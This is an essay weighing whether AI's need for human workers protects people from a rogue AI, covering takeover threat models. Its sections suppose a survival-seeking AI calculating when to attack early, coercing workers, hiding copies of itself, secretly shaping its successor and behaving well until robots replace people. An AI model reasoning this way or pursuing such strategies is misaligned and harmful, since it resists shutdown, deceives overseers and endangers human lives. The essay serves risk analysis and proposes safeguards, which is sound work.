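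In their 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues expect something closer to partnership. They list three ways in which one species has wiped out another: competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these fits AI today, because people give AI its resources, AI can't hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They accept that a superintelligent AI might not need people if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. But they expect the path there to be long, with a chance for people to intervene at each major step.

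The comparison between people and oxygen-producing plants is less comforting than it is meant to be. People know that they need plants, but they have cleared about a third of the forest that covered the Earth after the last ice age, mostly for crops and livestock. Because people depend on plants, they have protected plants in general and wheat in particular, but this dependence has done little to protect any one forest.

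### Killing first and rebuilding later

An AI could kill human workers without having a complete replacement ready, as long as it was confident of building one before its hardware wore out. A few capable robots with leftover chips and solar panels might keep a small remnant of the AI running for decades.

Whether this gamble makes sense depends partly on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving, and machines will be able to replace human workers in T years. Until then, there is a chance s each year that people will shut the AI down or replace it. If it is certain to survive once the machines are ready, it does better to attack now when

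(chance the attack works) × (chance it can then rebuild) > (1 − s)^T

The right-hand side is the AI's chance of lasting until the machines are ready:

| Yearly chance of shutdown or replacement | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

With a 1 percent yearly risk and ten years to wait, the AI should attack early only if its combined chance of winning and rebuilding is above 90 percent. With a 20 percent yearly risk, a combined chance of 11 percent would be enough.

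Companies now replace their leading models within months. A model that regarded its own replacement as death would have almost nothing to gain by waiting, while one that expected its successors to share its goals could wait. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would also have reason to hurry because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Better monitoring makes waiting riskier for a hostile AI, but it also makes an early attack less likely to work.

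AI Impacts' main reply is that the AI couldn't be confident of rebuilding, because its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't solve this, since most people have good hands and still can't do most jobs. If the AI tested its skills first, people could notice. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to detect an AI making chips or running its own power grid than one lying about its goals.

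The dependence argument is strongest here, because a modern chip factory uses as much electricity as a town, so nobody could build one in secret. But an AI might not need secrecy. If companies paid it to run their factories, it could practise openly and would appear to be doing its job well. People may also notice a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. AI Impacts itself worries that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes.

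One reader objected in a comment that AI Impacts never imagines being the AI and trying to solve these problems, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions, such as stockpiling spare parts or running the chips more slowly and keeping them cool. These measures would give the AI more time, but not the ability to run a chip factory.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI could also get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. It would still have a reason not to kill everyone, but that reason would no longer lead it to treat people well.

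AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are scattered around the world and have different loyalties, and that this would be much harder to get than the cooperation of a small, hand-picked group. That is true if the workers have to know whom they are helping, but in ordinary times they don't. A quartz miner in North Carolina doesn't know which computer the quartz will end up in, and would go on working for an AI as long as the wages arrived. After a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, wages would mean much less, and the AI would have to rely more on threats.

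People can be forced to build even advanced technology. In 1944 and 1945, prisoners from the German concentration camp Mittelbau-Dora built V-2 rockets in underground tunnels. About 60,000 people passed through the camp, and roughly a third of them died. But the camp depended on guards and engineers who supported the system or went along with it. An AI without enough armed robots would need human guards too, and they could change sides.

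AI could also make individual workers easier to replace. In *The industrial explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson expect AI-directed human labour to come before automated factories because it requires only better thinking, not new machines. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AIs coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Almost anyone could replace a labourer who follows instructions through an earpiece, so that labourer has much less bargaining power than an engineer who alone knows how to fix a machine.

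Being needed gives workers little protection if they can be replaced, as the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, shows. In the 1780s enslaved people made up almost nine tenths of its population, and the planters could not have produced sugar without them. Yet the planters worked so many of them to death that they had to import tens of thousands more each year. Enslaved people benefited from the planters' dependence only once they acted together. They rebelled in 1791, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

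### Mistakes about whom it needs

An AI capable of killing everyone might still misjudge which people it needs. Nobody has a full list of the people and materials that AI relies on, and even the chip industry doesn't always know where its weak points are. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people outside the industry first learned that two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon used in chipmaking. Both companies stopped production, and chipmakers got by on stocks and other suppliers. An AI that had killed those other suppliers couldn't do the same.

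People have made this kind of mistake themselves. In 1958 the Chinese government told citizens to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, and with fewer sparrows the insects multiplied and damaged crops, which made a famine worse. The government took sparrows off its list of pests in 1960.

A very capable AI should make fewer such mistakes, and if it knew how uncertain it was, it would keep many more people alive than it thought necessary. This is a good argument for a single, careful AI, but a weaker one if there are many AIs, because each would depend on the human economy but suffer only part of the loss from damaging it. Fishing fleets off Newfoundland depended on cod, but they overfished despite scientists' warnings until the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a related point about takeover attempts,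 which is that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from mass death.

### An AI that doesn't mind ending

AI Impacts admits that its argument works only for an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive to pursue them. But it adds that an AI without such goals would have less use for control of the world's resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. If this is right, the AIs most motivated to kill everyone would also have the most reason to wait until they could survive without people.

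An AI that needs people might still kill them if it could achieve its goal without surviving afterwards. If somebody carelessly told it to minimise the global warming that humans cause in future, it could succeed by killing everyone, even if its servers stopped a day later. A human group that wanted everyone dead could also give an AI that goal deliberately. AI Impacts also notes that some people kill others and themselves. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, including himself.

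It is also unclear whether each copy of an AI would have to value survival, or only the group of copies. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes hundreds of thousands of copies of one model working together. In the scenario, a single copy doesn't care about being shut down, because its work routinely involves that, but the group tries to preserve itself, much as a company tries to survive as employees leave. If so, single copies might take risks that the group would avoid. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of the long-term caution that the dependence argument relies on, but they weren't trying to kill anyone.

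Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared mostly about the near future would be less likely to take over, since it would gain less from ruling later, and more willing to accept a deal with people. But being short-sighted wouldn't make it any more careful about the people who keep it running.

### Who would be protected

The dependence argument doesn't apply to misuse or accidents, because in those cases no AI is weighing its own survival. Richards and colleagues use it only to dispute the risk of extinction by a rogue superintelligence.

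Even a rogue AI that thought carefully about its own survival would have a reason to spare only the people it needed. Cotra suggests asking how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that AIs would need tens of millions of workers. If they needed 50 million, that would be about 0.6 percent of humanity, and their need for workers would not protect everyone else.

But those 50 million people have families, and they depend on others to grow their food, build their homes and treat them when they are ill. The table shows how the result changes if the AI has to keep their families and these other workers alive too. The multipliers are only illustrative.

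| People the AI keeps alive | Number | Share of humanity | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million workers | 50 million | 0.6% | 8.15 billion |
| The workers and three relatives each | 200 million | 2.4% | 8.0 billion |
| Those households, and four more people to supply each member | 1 billion | 12% | 7.2 billion |
| Everyone in China, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 2.4 billion | 29% | 5.8 billion |

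Even under the most generous of these assumptions about how many people the AI would need, more than five billion people would be unnecessary to it. The AI's dependence on people is therefore a much stronger argument against extinction than against mass death.

The table probably understates the protection in practice, because it would be hard to kill billions of people and leave the rest working normally. Diseases and famines would kill needed workers too. A pandemic that killed one person in five at random would kill ten million of the 50 million workers, and many of the others would stay at home. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, and the disruption still contributed to a chip shortage that stopped car factories for weeks at a time. An AI that understood this would avoid worldwide disasters for as long as it needed a worldwide supply chain.

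An AI that needed people would have less reason to prevent a disaster confined to one region. The International Rescue Committee estimated that war and its aftermath caused about 5.4 million deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Critics think the true number was much lower, but by most estimates it was still mass death. The deaths did not break the electronics industry's supply chain. Miners in the affected part of the country, some of them working under armed groups, kept producing tantalum ore for the industry during those years.

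### Waiting for the robots

The usual answer to the dependence argument is that a hostile AI would accept depending on people and wait. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. AI systems that wanted to take over would mostly behave well and let this happen. Karnofsky compares them to a population that doesn't revolt against its government until it sees a real chance of winning. There might be scattered incidents in the meantime, but he doesn't expect them to make the world stop using AI, and the world kept using it after the July 2026 break-in.

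In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional American company's AI could perhaps seize power openly in late 2027, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead. The American government, racing against China, then has it build robots as fast as possible. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. The co-authors say they aren't attached to the details, and they also wrote an ending in which people stay in control.

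On this view, needing people delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Companies routinely try to replace people they still need. Uber relied on human drivers while it spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to build cars that didn't need them. It sold the project in 2020 and still relies mostly on drivers, so such efforts can take much longer than planned. The number of horses and mules on American farms and in American cities fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and lorries took over most of their work.

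A delay could still be very valuable. It would give people time to learn how to check an AI's goals and let them see automation spreading through mines, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues' checkpoints would then be real opportunities, but people might not use them. Each step would make somebody money, and Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to go ahead because the first country with a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain huge economic and military advantages. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI could manage without the few people still in the supply chain. If the AI had behaved well throughout, people could learn little from its record, because a hostile AI waiting for its chance would have behaved the same way.

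Waiting would be hard for the AI too, because companies would probably replace it many times over ten years, and each new model might have different goals. In AI 2027, the AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own interests. That is technically difficult, since people haven't yet found a reliable way to give an AI the goals they want. An AI that couldn't do it would have to hide a copy of itself and keep it running for years, or give up on waiting.

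### Ruling people instead of killing them

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for essential physical work. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes this outcome, since it covers people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" by AI.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction and near-extinction from two outcomes in which most people may live. In one, people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. In the other, AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. The paper describes a version in which AI keeps humanity in something like a wildlife refuge, and a happier one in which AI takes over the world's government but otherwise lets people flourish, and some might even worship it.

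An AI that needed labour would probably keep its workers at the mines and power stations, healthy enough to work and unable to organise, rather than in a refuge. It might still allow or cause mass death among everyone else. Greenblatt points out that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. But he also thinks a weaker AI might kill a larger share of humanity during a takeover, because it would have fewer other ways to ensure it won. A weak AI would also be the most likely to depend on human workers, so it would have to weigh the loss of their labour against the danger that people could fight back.

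John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the likely death toll. Levin thinks people would fight back, so he doubts that an expanding AI industry would kill them while they stood by. He thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction.

The workers' protection would end once robots could do their jobs, and Greenblatt's estimates suggest that this later period is more dangerous. He puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at 25 percent. About 15 percentage points of that come from AI industry making the Earth unlivable, about 5 from killing during the takeover, and about 4 from AI that actively wants people dead. The AI's need for workers would mainly reduce deaths during the takeover, because an industry large enough to boil the oceans would no longer need human technicians.

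After that, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them at all. Greenblatt thinks sparing them would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, which is a reason to hope it would let them live even if it didn't need them.

### Ten years, or less

AI's dependence on people can protect humanity from extinction until the mid-2030s only if AI keeps needing large numbers of people in many countries and no AI can rebuild from leftover machines. Any AI able to kill everyone would also have to understand its own needs, care about its future and think it safer to wait than to attack.

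The number of workers AI needs could fall a long way without reaching zero. If AI needs 50 million people now and the number halves every two years, it will still need about 1.6 million in ten years. To fall to 5,000 in that time, few enough for an AI to bribe or coerce, the number would have to halve every nine months. That would be extraordinarily fast for mines, power stations and chip factories, so by this estimate AI's need for workers is more likely than not to protect people for a decade.

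AI's need for people could stop protecting them sooner if progress were sudden. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, an economy that started at 1 percent of the size AI needed could reach full size in under seven years. But the doubling begins only once machines can do every necessary job, including repairing each other, and nobody knows when that will be. Microscopic machines that copied themselves could make the size of the robot workforce irrelevant.

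An AI could also kill people while it still depended on them for its supply chain. If it expected people to shut it down within months, it might gamble on being able to rebuild without them, and an AI with a badly chosen goal might not care whether it could rebuild. Neither danger would show up in a count of robots. Cotra argues that companies shouldn't wait for AI to become obviously self-sufficient before they put safeguards in place, partly because AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into providing what they still lack. She also suggests watching for an AI trying to become less dependent on people, since one that tried to take over before it was self-sufficient would have to do this.

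Governments could try to keep AI dependent on people by limiting the number of general-purpose robots or requiring human crews at power stations and chip factories. Such rules would keep people able to stop work if something went wrong. They would also make chips and electricity more expensive, and a country that adopted them alone would risk falling behind its rivals.
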